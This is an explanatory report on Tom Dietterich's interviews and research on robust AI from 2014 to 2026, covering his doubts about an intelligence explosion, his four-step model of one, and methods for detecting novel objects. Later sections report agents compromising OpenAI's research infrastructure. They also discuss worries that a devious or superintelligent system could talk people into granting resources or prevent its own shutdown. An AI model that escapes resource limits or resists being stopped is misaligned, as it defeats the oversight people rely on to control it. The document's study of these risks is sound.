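# Tom Dietterich's podcasts and interviews on robust and trustworthy AI, 2014 to 2026

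## Who Tom Dietterich is and where he has been interviewed

Thomas G. Dietterich is a computer scientist and distinguished professor emeritus at Oregon State University. He entered machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs work out rules from examples, in the late 1970s, when the whole field could fit into one room. Since 2014 he has explained AI and its risks in interviews, podcasts and public lectures, to audiences ranging from grant-makers to students at his old college. He doubts that AI threatens human survival. He thinks its main danger lies in systems that fail without detecting the failure, a view that comes from his research on robust AI, meaning AI that keeps working, or at least fails safely, under conditions its builders did not foresee.

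### A career spent with imperfect methods

Dietterich earned a mathematics degree from Oberlin College in Ohio in 1977, then a master's at the University of Illinois and a doctorate at Stanford, and joined Oregon State University in 1985. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an episode of Oberlin's podcast Running to the Noise, he recalls reading Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* for a political philosophy course at the college and wondering how people get from common sense to quantum mechanics by rational steps. Machine learning looked to him like a way to automate some of that. Oregon State counts him among the founders of machine learning in his official biography, *Thomas G. Dietterich*. When Oberlin's president asked whether "founder" was the right word, he said it wasn't, because AI dates from 1956, when he was two. He would call himself one of its first graduate students.

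In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Machine Learning*, a podcast in which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell interviews fellow pioneers, Dietterich recalls that early machine learning researchers expected a program to find *the* right answer. If it produced a different logical formula from the one they expected, they counted that as a miss, even if the formula fitted the examples just as well. His view changed after a 1984 paper by the theorist Leslie Valiant, who counted a learning method as successful if it gave, with high probability, an approximately correct answer. Dietterich found this baffling at first, but he now dates statistical machine learning from that paper because it made it acceptable for researchers to be wrong some of the time. His slogan, "machine learning means always having to say you're sorry," refers to the resulting need to plan for failures.

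Much of Dietterich's best-known research combines imperfect models to get more accurate answers. Ensemble methods train many models and combine their votes, and he wrote one of the standard reviews of them. Error-correcting output codes turn a choice among many categories into a series of yes-or-no questions, with enough redundancy that a few wrong answers do not spoil the result. His MAXQ framework for hierarchical reinforcement learning breaks a long task into subtasks, which a program learns by trial and error. In *AI Profiles*, he told Neumann (2019) that MAXQ was his proudest achievement. Seven years later he told Mitchell that his hierarchical work had been elegant but not practical.

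That dissatisfaction pushed him towards ecology. (He dates the turn to about 1996 in the Oberlin interview and about 2000 in Mitchell's, so his dates are best treated as recollections.) He worked with ecologists on forecasting bird migration, managing wildfires and invasive species, and recognising insects from photographs. He returns to one problem from the insect work throughout the later interviews. His group's program could tell 54 kinds of freshwater insect apart, but the United States has about 1,200 species and the world some 76,000, and samples scooped from streams also contain leaves and trash. In slides for a 2024 conference talk, Dietterich (2024) recalls a simple estimate from 2011 of how well the program could separate new kinds from known ones. When it was set to mistake new kinds for known ones at the same rate as known kinds for new ones, the error rate was 20 percent. He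 judged the program unusable until someone solved that problem.

Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, from 2014 to 2016, when he first had to answer public questions about runaway AI. In 2024 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) gave him its Award for Research Excellence, which has gone to 25 scientists since 1985, according to Oberlin College.

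### The terms he uses

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories, as a spam filter sorts email into wanted and unwanted. It learns to do this from examples, called training data, such as emails that people have already marked. An ordinary classifier has no category for "none of these", so it assigns an unfamiliar object to one of the categories it knows. Dietterich calls this the open category problem, and the insects are an example.

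Anomaly detection means scoring each input by how much it differs from the expected data, so that unusual cases can raise an alarm. A bank does something similar when it holds a card payment from a country the cardholder has never visited. Dietterich lists other uses on his website, *Thomas G. Dietterich*, including detecting new kinds of failure in sensor networks and new kinds of attack on computers. He works on the sensor problem in a project with 750 weather stations in 22 African countries, where he tries to detect when a station needs a technician.

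A competence model is a system's own estimate of where its decisions are reliable. A phone that unlocks by face recognition works in a roughly similar way, since it requires the passcode when the match is poor. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, a summer school lecture, Dietterich (2024) sketches the general arrangement, in which the system computes a competence score for each input and the classifier abstains unless the score is above a set threshold. When Neumann asked Dietterich in 2019 about his most interesting current project, Dietterich named competence models. He explained that existing methods were accurate in aggregate but had difficulty estimating how far to trust any single prediction.

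Researchers divide that doubt about a prediction into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variation or noise in the outcomes, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the system's lack of relevant data or knowledge. For example, a bus might run anywhere from zero to ten minutes late. A commuter who has caught it for years knows this pattern but still cannot say when the bus will come today, which is aleatoric uncertainty. A newcomer does not know the pattern, and this additional, epistemic uncertainty shrinks with every week of catching the bus.

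People in the field disagree about where to draw the line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Dietterich's working definition is that uncertainty is epistemic if more data of the same sort would remove it, and aleatoric otherwise. By this definition, the commuter's uncertainty about when the bus will arrive is aleatoric even if a traffic app could give the exact time, because the app provides a new sort of information.

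A large language model (LLM) is a neural network (a program made of layers of simple adjustable units) trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. ChatGPT runs on such models. In *The Many Flavors of Artificial Intelligence & Understanding Large Language Models*, Dietterich introduces the idea to general audiences by counting which words follow which in two volumes of Sherlock Holmes stories. Using those counts, a program that chooses each word based only on the previous two writes sentences such as "So I think that her dowry will run to considerably over the telephone directory." Every three-word sequence in that sentence comes from Conan Doyle, but the sentence as a whole makes no sense.

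An LLM examines several thousand preceding words and learns during training how much each matters for predicting the next. Given the same opening about the dowry, Microsoft's Copilot continued in good Victorian style and supposed a sum of "perhaps five thousand pounds". In the real story, the dowry is more than six figures. Fluent, plausible errors like this became central to Dietterich's criticism of LLMs after 2022.

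Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed millions would not qualify if societies could recover. Dietterich's early statements on existential risk mostly concern the intelligence explosion, a supposed chain reaction in which AI repeatedly improves itself and far exceeds human ability.

### The interviews and what survives of them

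Three sources preserve Dietterich's words best. Neumann's interview appeared in AI Matters, the newsletter of a computing society's special interest group on AI. It looks like a written exchange, because one of his answers includes the journal, volume and page numbers of an article, so it is probably the most carefully worded of all the interviews. Oberlin College publishes a clean transcript of his conversation with its president, Carmen Twillie Ambar. The college gives no date, but he mentions GPT-5, so the conversation took place no earlier than August 2025, when OpenAI released that model. The transcript still contains slips of memory. For example, he dates the invention of the transformer, the design behind LLMs, to the early 2020s, but Google researchers published it in 2017.

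Mitchell's podcast also has a full transcript, but it is rough and apparently machine-made. The textbook authors Duda and Hart appear as "dude on heart", and Dietterich's first supervisor, Ryszard Michalski, as "Richard Makowski". Readers can nearly always work out the meaning, but names and technical terms need checking before anyone quotes them. In an interview published by Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Mitchell said he wanted episodes that anybody could follow and that would still surprise professionals.

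Two other records are other people's write-ups of what Dietterich said. GiveWell (2014), a charity evaluator, published notes of a conversation between Dietterich and its analyst Alexander Berger. It states that its staff compiled the notes as an overview of his major points, so they are good evidence for his positions but weak evidence for his wording. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, mixes direct quotations with paraphrase in an article for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Although the article is dated 2016, it reports results that Dietterich's team presented at a conference in 2018, so at least that part was written later. The institute was also funding the work. It had recommended a $200,000 grant for his project on anomaly detection, and the article belongs to a series about its grants, so readers can expect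 a clear account of the project but little critical questioning.

The remaining podcasts survive as recordings with notes:

- The machine learning show TWIML interviewed him twice, for The TWIML AI Podcast's *What Does it Mean for a Machine to “Understand”?* (2019) and The TWIML AI Podcast's *AI Trends 2024* (2024).
- The Gradient's *Thomas Dietterich* was that podcast's hundredth episode, with Daniel Bashir as host.
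- For Eye on A.I. (2024) he spoke with Craig S. Smith, a former New York Times journalist.

None of these shows publishes a transcript with its show notes. Metacast, a third-party podcast app, advertises transcripts of the second TWIML episode and the Eye on A.I. episode.

Microsoft Research's *Fireside Chat with Tom Dietterich* comes with even less information, only the names of the speakers, Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, who were students at Stanford together. The list ends with two appearances from 2023, a piece on AIhub (a website about AI research) and a lecture in Valencia for ValgrAI (a Spanish graduate school and research network). Dietterich has also appeared on Oregon State's own podcasts, once with the roboticist Kagan Tumer on ethics and policy in robotics and once to explain data science. The table omits these episodes because Oregon State describes each in only a line or two.

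| Date | Appearance and host | Audience | Subject | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 28, 2014 | GiveWell, Alexander Berger | Donors and grant-makers | Social risks of AI; safety research | Notes by the interviewer's organisation |
| 2018 | Microsoft Research, Eric Horvitz | Researchers | Informal conversation | Recording, no summary |
| Dated September 30, 2016; partly 2018 or later | Future of Life Institute, Kumar | Readers concerned about AI risk | Unfamiliar objects and safe responses | Edited article with quotations |
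| March 10, 2019 | AI Matters, Neumann | Computer scientists | Career; human and AI teams | Questions and answers in writing |
| November 7, 2019 | The TWIML AI Podcast 315, Sam Charrington | Practitioners | Machine "understanding" | Recording, show notes |
| July 2023 | AIhub | Followers of AI research | AI after ChatGPT | Web article |
| 2023 | ValgrAI lecture, Valencia | Researchers and students | Shortcomings of LLMs | Recorded lecture |
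| November 2023 | The Gradient 100, Daniel Bashir | Technical listeners | Philosophy of science; limits of statistical learning | Recording, timed outline |
| January 8, 2024 | The TWIML AI Podcast 666, Sam Charrington | Practitioners | LLMs, false output, uncertainty | Recording, reading list |
| October 9, 2024 | Eye on A.I. 212, Craig S. Smith | General and business listeners | Novel objects; AI in science | Recording, timed notes |
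| Undated; August 2025 or later | Oberlin College, Carmen Twillie Ambar | Students, alumni, the public | Promise and problems of AI | Full transcript, tidied |
| March 9, 2026 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Tom Mitchell | General public and professionals | History and state of machine learning | Full transcript, uncorrected |

Show notes establish which subjects came up, and time stamps indicate roughly how long each one lasted, but neither records what Dietterich said. For example, the reading list for the January 2024 TWIML episode includes both *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Microsoft researchers reported early signs of general intelligence in GPT-4, and *Embers of Autoregression*, which traces failures of LLMs to their training in predicting the next word. The list alone doesn't show which paper he sided with, or whether he thought both had a point.

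Producers sometimes summarise a guest's view. According to the notes for Eye on A.I., Dietterich favours using a foundation model, a large general-purpose network trained on broad data, to capture the variability of the world. This is a little more useful than a topic heading, but a producer wrote it to attract listeners, and it leaves out Dietterich's reasons and any conditions he attached. His lecture slides are a safer guide to his views on the same subjects because he wrote them himself, although they state his conclusions briefly and often omit the argument he would have made aloud.

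## 2014 to 2015: why he doubted runaway superintelligence

According to GiveWell's notes, Dietterich said on April 28, 2014, that he saw no evidence that an intelligence explosion was likely, though he would not rule one out. He added that most AI researchers thought it possible to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with many of a person's abilities to perceive and make decisions. He doubted that such a machine would keep improving itself, and that anyone had much reason to pay for it.

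### Full disks and weak incentives

Dietterich's first doubt was that memory limits would keep a system's abilities from growing exponentially. A system that learns from experience keeps storing what it encounters, but its storage is finite, so its memories eventually overwhelm it unless it can work out what to forget. Very few researchers were studying machine forgetting. His example was CALO, a digital assistant he had worked on in the 2000s with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. CALO could run for about a week before it filled its disks. Several of its researchers went on to develop Apple's Siri, which he noted clearly posed no danger of runaway improvement.

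CALO is a good example of an engineering limit, but it isn't enough to establish the general conclusion. The argument works only if all the improvement must happen inside one machine that never stops running. A program that designs a better program and then halts would avoid the limit.

Dietterich's second reason for doubt was that few companies would invest in AGI. He saw great value in automating tasks that machines do better than people, and much less in automating what people already do well, so companies would keep building specialised tools. This argument overlooks that companies would also buy a machine no better than a person if it cost less or worked through the night. In the same conversation, Dietterich said that machines had already eliminated many middle management positions.

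He described in more detail the dangers that don't require superintelligence. He called AI-enabled crime an important short-term risk. One example was malware that mutates over time, which nobody had yet seen but he thought was feasible. The people who released it probably wouldn't care how far the damage spread. Other malware could imitate users on banking websites, and bots could spread false stories on social networks to cause panic and move share prices.

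Autonomous weapons raised a similar problem. An autonomous drone might follow the military's rules of engagement more consistently than one with a human operator, but in criminal hands it would follow whatever rules the criminals chose. Some prominent researchers wanted governments to ban such weapons, and Dietterich replied that violations would be hard to detect. GiveWell's notes contain no explicit ranking of risks, but he spoke of crime and autonomous weapons as feasible and said he had seen no evidence for an intelligence explosion.

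### The public argument of 2015

Within a year the question had reached the newspapers. Oregon State University's *EECS's Tom Dietterich at the Forefront of AI Dialog* (2015) quotes the remarks that caused the stir: Bill Gates was "concerned about super intelligence", Stephen Hawking warned that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat". As president of AAAI, Dietterich gave the academic response in articles, on video and on the radio. He found the change disorienting. In Communications of the ACM's video *Rise of Concerns about AI* (October 2015), he recalls that AI researchers had heard for years that computers were too stupid, then suddenly faced people who feared computers were getting too smart.

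Dietterich replied that AI was more likely to fail than to turn against people. *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015), an Oregon State press release, quotes him on self-driving cars and on robots that carry out rescues or operate weapons. "The biggest risk is that those algorithms may not always work," he said, and he wanted engineers to build systems that stay safe even when their AI components make errors. He expected the most imminent malicious threat to come from people using AI to attack other computer systems.

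Stauth also reports that Dietterich considered self-aware machines bent on exterminating humanity "more science fiction than scientific fact". The wording is Stauth's paraphrase. A similar sentence that caused an argument online came from an essay Dietterich wrote with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, his predecessor on these questions at AAAI. They announced the essay on January 26, 2015, in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for a computing research blog. Critics quoted the essay as stating that AI doomsday scenarios "belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". Defenders of the two men did not dispute that sentence, but complained that the critics had stopped mid-paragraph, just before an admission that a great deal of work remained.

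The sentence does not appear in *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), the version Dietterich and Horvitz published in a professional journal that October. They say there that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits of computation. But they add that nobody had studied the possibility formally, and that self-design might still bring significant jumps in ability. They urge computer scientists to keep studying how people might lose control of AI "via any pathway", even if the risk looks very small and distant.

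Most of the article concerns nearer problems:

- Programming errors could make an AI system fail, especially in situations its designers did not foresee.
- Attackers could change a system's behaviour by tampering with its training data.
- A system could obey an instruction too literally, like the sorcerer's apprentice's broom. Told to reach the airport as quickly as possible, a car might drive at 125 miles an hour.
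- A person who has to take over suddenly from a machine may not know what is going on, as has happened to airline pilots.
- Automation could widen inequality.

Another scenario in the article falls between everyday failure and superintelligence. It involves an autonomous system with access to financial markets, large weapons or machines for making biological molecules. Without careful oversight, such a system could be especially dangerous, and it "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

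Despite his doubts, Dietterich supported safety research. He had complained to GiveWell that funding agencies cared less about safety than about making AI more capable, and he hoped that foundations would pay for meetings of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and economists. When Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which later funded some of Dietterich's work, Dietterich told Stauth that the attention was "long-overdue" and the money "a very important step".

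He also signed the institute's open letter of January 2015, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. AAAI's magazine printed the earliest signatures in order, with his second, after that of Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. The list also includes Musk, Hawking and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory. People with such different opinions could all sign because the letter called for research on making AI do what people want and took no position on how likely extinction was. But the letter is in some tension with one of his 2014 arguments, because it describes a cycle in which even small improvements in AI are worth large sums, which then draw more investment into research.

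### Four steps to an explosion

Dietterich gave his most careful account of the subject in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), a short essay for the website Edge. He objects to the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, in which AI becomes a kind of "Smartonium" that explodes once enough of it is in one place. An explosion would not happen by accident, he argues, because it would require a system that can repeat four steps:

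1. The system conducts experiments on the world. Pure reasoning can extend knowledge in mathematics and parts of physics, but most sciences need evidence. Dietterich thought this step clearly feasible.
2. The experiments reveal new simplifying structures, meaning regularities that let a computer avoid an impossibly long search.
3. The system uses those discoveries to design and build new algorithms and computing devices. He thought this feasible too.
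4. The system gives its new devices autonomy and resources, so that they can repeat the process and produce still more powerful "offspring". He knew of no system that had done this.

The second step uses an argument from computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires. Suppose a design involves 60 yes-or-no choices and the only way to find the best design is to try all 2⁶⁰ combinations, about a billion billion. A computer twice as fast could handle only one more choice in the same time. Many interesting problems appear to behave like this in the worst case, so a machine that only made itself faster would soon gain very little and would have to keep finding shortcuts to improve further. This obstacle is real but smaller than it first appears, because the exponential growth in work applies to finding guaranteed exact answers, and a self-improving system could use good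 approximations instead.

Dietterich does not rely on the obstacle either, writing that few engineers or computer scientists would claim their research has reached its limits. He considers regulating the third step, since most AI systems of the time did work such as logistics or medical diagnosis and never designed new algorithms. But he expects such rules to be hard to enforce. He would instead block the fourth step by limiting the resources that an automated designer can give the systems it creates. Most of these systems would fail, as most first prototypes do, but with enough attempts "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion".

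Dietterich thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely, provided that people refuse to give autonomy to systems they neither understand nor control. The same condition underlies a remark he made on American public radio in July 2015. According to Oregon State, when the host asked him to imagine that AI one day ran the world, he interrupted to say, "We will not let AI run the world."

### Would near-term safety work be enough?

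Readers who feared superintelligence thought that Dietterich and Horvitz had avoided the hard problem of controlling it. In the January essay they said that machines that take orders too literally were "not a new problem", and that an AI system should judge what people would consider reasonable, monitor itself and stop to ask for directions. One critic answered that these remedies were far beyond the technology of the day. He added that superintelligence makes control a different kind of problem, because an operator can stop a car that has misunderstood an instruction, but a system much cleverer than its operators might foresee and prevent any attempt to stop it. He suspected that the two researchers didn't believe such a system would ever exist.

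That suspicion doesn't fit the Edge essay or what Dietterich told GiveWell. His best reply concerns the fourth step. If people withhold resources from the early generations of a self-improving system, they never have to control the superintelligence that later generations might produce. Near-term work would help, because a machine that monitors itself and asks for guidance is easier to keep within limits.

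The reply works only if those limits hold. Dietterich mentions the worry that a "devious" system could talk people into giving it more resources, and dismisses it as great science fiction. He says limiting a new system's resources is easy, and that engineers do it every day when they test new devices. But ordinary devices don't look for ways out of the test. He doesn't discuss companies that have strong commercial reasons to relax the limits.

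### The arguments in 2026

The argument about incentives has held up worst, because AI companies now spend heavily on automating AI research, which people already do well. Naam (2026) is sceptical of an intelligence explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, but his host's introduction to the essay includes a report that OpenAI ranks self-improving AI above making models that sell. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the company's figures for October, when the median OpenAI researcher used AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves) worth $2,400 a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents.

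Dietterich expected memory to be a barrier, but it has not been one, at least for improvement from one model to the next. Agents still have limited memories, but no single agent has to run for years, because it can contribute an idea or some code to a successor model and then stop. OpenAI researchers told the company that people had supplied the sampled ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra model, but that the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

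On self-improvement, there is strong evidence that AI now speeds up AI research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI tracked tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Its agents completed 23 percent of them without help in March and 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Part of the gain may come from researchers choosing better which tasks to delegate. The results also vary widely by type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the agents failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

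METR, an outside group, found a similar trend at Anthropic, another leading AI company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

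AI can speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose one unit of improvement in AI helps researchers make *r* more units, which lead to another *r*², and so on. If *r* stays below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *r*). If *r* is one half, for example, the feedback doubles the original gain and then fades. The improvement continues without limit only if *r* stays at 1 or above. The rate of progress could double in either case, so a doubling doesn't show how much each gain contributes to the next.

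Naam estimated in September that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which in this simplified picture puts *r* between 0.1 and 0.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), drew the opposite conclusion from METR's findings. He saw no clear bottleneck, and calculated by simple extrapolation that full self-improvement might be less than a year away. Naam replied later in November, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what agents do in real research. At an 80 percent success rate, they imply task lengths 33 times those OpenAI measured internally. The explosion remains unproven, but Dietterich's 2014 position that there was "no evidence" for it is now too strong.

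His four steps have held up better than his predictions. AI systems now routinely run experiments and write code for new AI systems, so most of the safety he described depends on the fourth step, giving resources to offspring. In its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI says that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. But agents there already launch other agents to help them, which is a small version of the fourth step. The company also says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist hoped the industry would slow down.

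Limiting resources has also proved harder than Dietterich expected. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran their training environments, then brought it back with tighter restrictions. In August it confined its Astra models to more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to the Astra models for the affected kind of training fell by 59.2 percent, but other models used more, which made up about 85 percent of the drop.

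## 2016 to 2022: how he explains AI that knows its limits

While newspapers were asking about superintelligence, Dietterich kept returning to a more modest failure by his group's insect classifier. The mix of insect species in a stream shows which pollutants have been in the water. To automate counting the insects, the group trained the classifier on photographs of 100 specimens of each of 54 kinds, which entomologists had collected. Dietterich recounts in *AI in Open Worlds* (2024) that the classifier was right about 90 percent of the time.

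That figure covered only the 54 kinds. The 20 percent error rate that made the program unusable was for telling new kinds from known ones. In a sample of 700 insects of known kinds and 300 of new kinds, the program would reject 140 of the known insects and count 60 of the new ones as species that might not live in the stream, so a biologist could blame the wrong pollutant.

This open category problem comes from the usual way of training classifiers. Dietterich explained to Kumar that they are trained as if the kinds of object in the training data, perhaps a thousand, were the only ones that exist. More data of the same sort can make the problem worse. His team found that as the training data grew, one standard method became very confident that objects of new kinds belonged to known ones. A neural network trained on photographs of ten kinds of object showed a similar effect when the team gave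 it icons from the computer game NetHack.

Photographs and game icons are easy to tell apart. Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, argues that researchers too often test on such easy cases, for example by training a program on handwritten digits and then showing it clothes. A fairer test trains the program on the digits 1 to 5 and then shows it the other five, which come from the same collection and look similar. Detecting a new kind of stonefly among known kinds is a problem of this harder type.

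### Setting the alarm

The Future of Life Institute's grant supported work on a remedy. Dietterich explained to Kumar that the system compares each object's anomaly score with an alarm threshold. If the score is higher, the system raises an alarm and then takes a safe action its designers chose in advance. A self-driving car might slow down and pull over.

Choosing the safe action is hard. If the strange object is a blanket of snow on an icy day, braking could cause a crash, so the car has to account for the road and the traffic behind it. Dietterich offered only a rule of thumb, that "removing energy from the system is a good idea".

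To set a threshold that limits false alarms, engineers can look at how known objects score. To limit missed alarms, they need to know how novel objects score, but they have no labelled examples of those, because they would have used any they had to train the classifier. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018), by Liu, Garrepalli, Dietterich and two others, presents a way to limit missed alarms without such examples. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard of success from the Valiant paper that had once baffled Dietterich.

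The method needs two collections of data. One contains only known kinds. The other is an unlabelled sample of what the system meets in use, and a share α of it is novel. For any threshold, let F be the share of scores at or below it. The mixed sample consists of known and novel objects, so F_mixed = (1 − α)F_known + αF_novel. Rearranging gives the one quantity that nobody can measure directly:

F_novel = (F_mixed − (1 − α)F_known) / α

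Suppose the mixed sample has 1,000 objects and α is 0.1, so 100 of them are novel. At some threshold, F_known is 0.94 and F_mixed is 0.847, so 847 of the 1,000 objects score at or below it. Known objects should account for 94 percent of 900, or 846. That leaves one novel object, so F_novel is 0.01. The other 99 novel objects raise alarms, as do 54 known ones (6 percent of 900). The algorithm picks the highest threshold that keeps F_novel within the chosen limit, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms.

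The subtraction is delicate. If chance had put 850 objects below the threshold instead of 847, the estimate would have been four missed novel objects instead of one. The guarantee therefore needs a lot of data. With *n* objects in each collection, Liu and colleagues require

n > ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

Here δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and ε is the extra share of misses allowed for sampling error. For α = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee requires about 7.9 million objects in each collection, but in practice the method needs far fewer. In simulations with 10,000 objects in each collection and a target of 98 percent, it caught 97.5 percent of novel objects on average. However, it raised false alarms for 8.8 percent of known objects, compared with 3.7 percent for a perfectly placed threshold.

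Users also have to supply α, and overestimating it is safer than underestimating it. If someone enters 0.12 in the example above, the formula gives an F_novel of 0.165 at the same threshold. The algorithm then lowers the threshold to reduce the apparent misses, so it catches at least as many novel objects as before but also stops more known ones. Underestimating α has the opposite effect and can let novel objects through.

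This kind of safety can bring many more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overstated α by 0.2 to 1 percentage points on six standard datasets, detection rose by 1 to 5 points and false alarms rose by 1 to 33.6 points.

The data also do not reveal a safe value of α. In a lecture three years later, *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Dietterich (2021) explained that under reasonable assumptions his group could estimate a figure that α almost certainly exceeds. The guarantee needs an upper bound, which someone who knows the streams or the roads still has to provide.

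The guarantee also assumes that the collection of known objects is clean and that both collections are random samples. When users overestimate α, novel objects must also tend to score higher than known ones. The most demanding assumption is that novel objects met later come from the same mix of kinds as those in the sample, although the proportion of novel objects can change. This is reasonable for a survey of stream insects but doubtful for roads, where people keep inventing vehicles, and it fails against an attacker who chooses what to show the system, as Liu and colleagues point out. Dietterich left this assumption out when he told Kumar that his team could find 99 percent of "all of these new objects".

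Even when every assumption holds, the 99 percent is an average, so the remaining 1 percent could all be the same dangerous thing. *GHOST*, a 2025 conference paper on the same problem, shows that performance can vary greatly between classes.

### Noticing what is missing

The guarantee holds whatever the quality of the anomaly detector, but a poor detector gives the user too many false alarms. For ordinary tables of measurements, good detectors look for points far from the rest. Dietterich's group found that this worked badly on the internal features of the deep (many-layered) networks used for images. In a test with 80 known and 20 novel kinds of object, two distance-based detectors did no better than guessing, ranking a random novel image as stranger than a random known one 51% and 44% of the time.

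A cruder method, which scored 0.72, treats an image as strange if its highest logit is low. The network turns the image into several hundred numbers, called features, which respond to patterns it has learned. Each known class has a logit, which is a sum of these features with weights specific to that class. In *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection*, Dietterich (2021) notes that this method "should not work", because a classifier doesn't need to keep information that doesn't help it classify.

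His explanation, which he presented in a seminar titled *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, is that such methods detect the absence of familiar features. A network that has never seen an elephant would flag one because the elephant's head fails to activate the features the network has, not because of the trunk and tusks, for which it has no features.

Dietterich and his colleague Alex Guyer tested this by blurring the main object in each photograph. The features that changed were those that respond to the object and not to its background. In photographs of novel objects, they found that nearly all the variation in the anomaly score came from features that normally signal a known object. Dietterich later reported similar results for vision transformers, a newer kind of network.

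They also predicted that training the network on 80 extra classes would give it richer features and so better detection, and the score rose from 0.76 to 0.89. They expected hiding a known object to cause false alarms, and when they blurred the known objects, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.54. The blurring result is weaker evidence than the feature-by-feature analysis, because a heavily blurred object is itself novel, so a detector of new features might also react to it.

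If the hypothesis is right, these detectors will fail in predictable ways. An elephant with wings still has all the features of an elephant, so the network will ignore the wings. The detector may wrongly flag a familiar object as novel if it is half hidden behind a tree. It can also miss a novel object beside a familiar one, because the familiar one keeps the highest logit high. This is a concern for self-driving cars on busy streets. Scoring each object separately would help with this last problem, but only if the system first finds the novel object.

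Later researchers have mostly accepted the diagnosis and looked for ways past it:

- *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which networks confidently mistake new categories for known ones that resemble them.
- Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, agree that existing methods rely on missing familiar features. They argue that networks also shrink other features that could reveal novelty, and they improved detection by using those as well. This fits an earlier result from Dietterich's group, in which a detector trained with the right answers scored 0.905 on features from which the highest logit extracted only 0.776.
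- *Empirical Evidences for the Effects of Feature Diversity in Open Set Recognition* (2025) supports his prediction about richer features, finding that more diverse ones can help networks to detect unknown classes.

On satellite images, *RSAJEV* (2026) reports a score of 0.91 for Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average for each known class. The same kind of measure scored only 0.45 to 0.63 in Dietterich and Guyer's tests. Distance can evidently work on some learned features, so Dietterich and Guyer's result doesn't hold for deep networks in general.

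Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that neither a classifier's uncertainty nor the distance between features is the same as novelty, and that larger models and more data don't remove the difference. Dietterich hopes to train on all available data, so that a network has the features to represent even a vehicle it has never seen. The evidence on diverse features suggests that this will catch more novel objects, but it doesn't answer Li and colleagues, who expect some errors to remain however good the features become.

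### Competence and the human team

Besides detecting strange objects, a competence-aware system should be able to predict how well its own plan will go. In the 2021 lecture on trustworthy machine learning, Dietterich described an assistant that manages tamarisk, an invasive tree, along a network of rivers. Before a person lets it act, the assistant gives a range within which its results should stay at each step. It learns this range from trial runs, then checks it against further runs and widens it to cover the errors. The widened ranges met their target in all 16 tests, while the original ranges met it in none. In battles from the game StarCraft, the widened ranges passed 5 of 16 tests on a strict count, or 14 after allowing for statistical error.

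This guarantee again holds only on average, across all the situations the assistant might start from. In the same lecture, Dietterich cited a theorem showing that a guarantee for each individual case is impossible without further assumptions about the data.

Some failures will therefore get past any competence model, and people have to catch them. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) discusses a dispute that followed the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Other researchers studied nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids that had avoided such accidents, and called them high-reliability organizations. Dietterich wants people and AI to form such an organization together. The table lists the five practices he described to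 Neumann, with the grades he gave AI in the 2021 lecture.

| Practice | What it requires of an AI system | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
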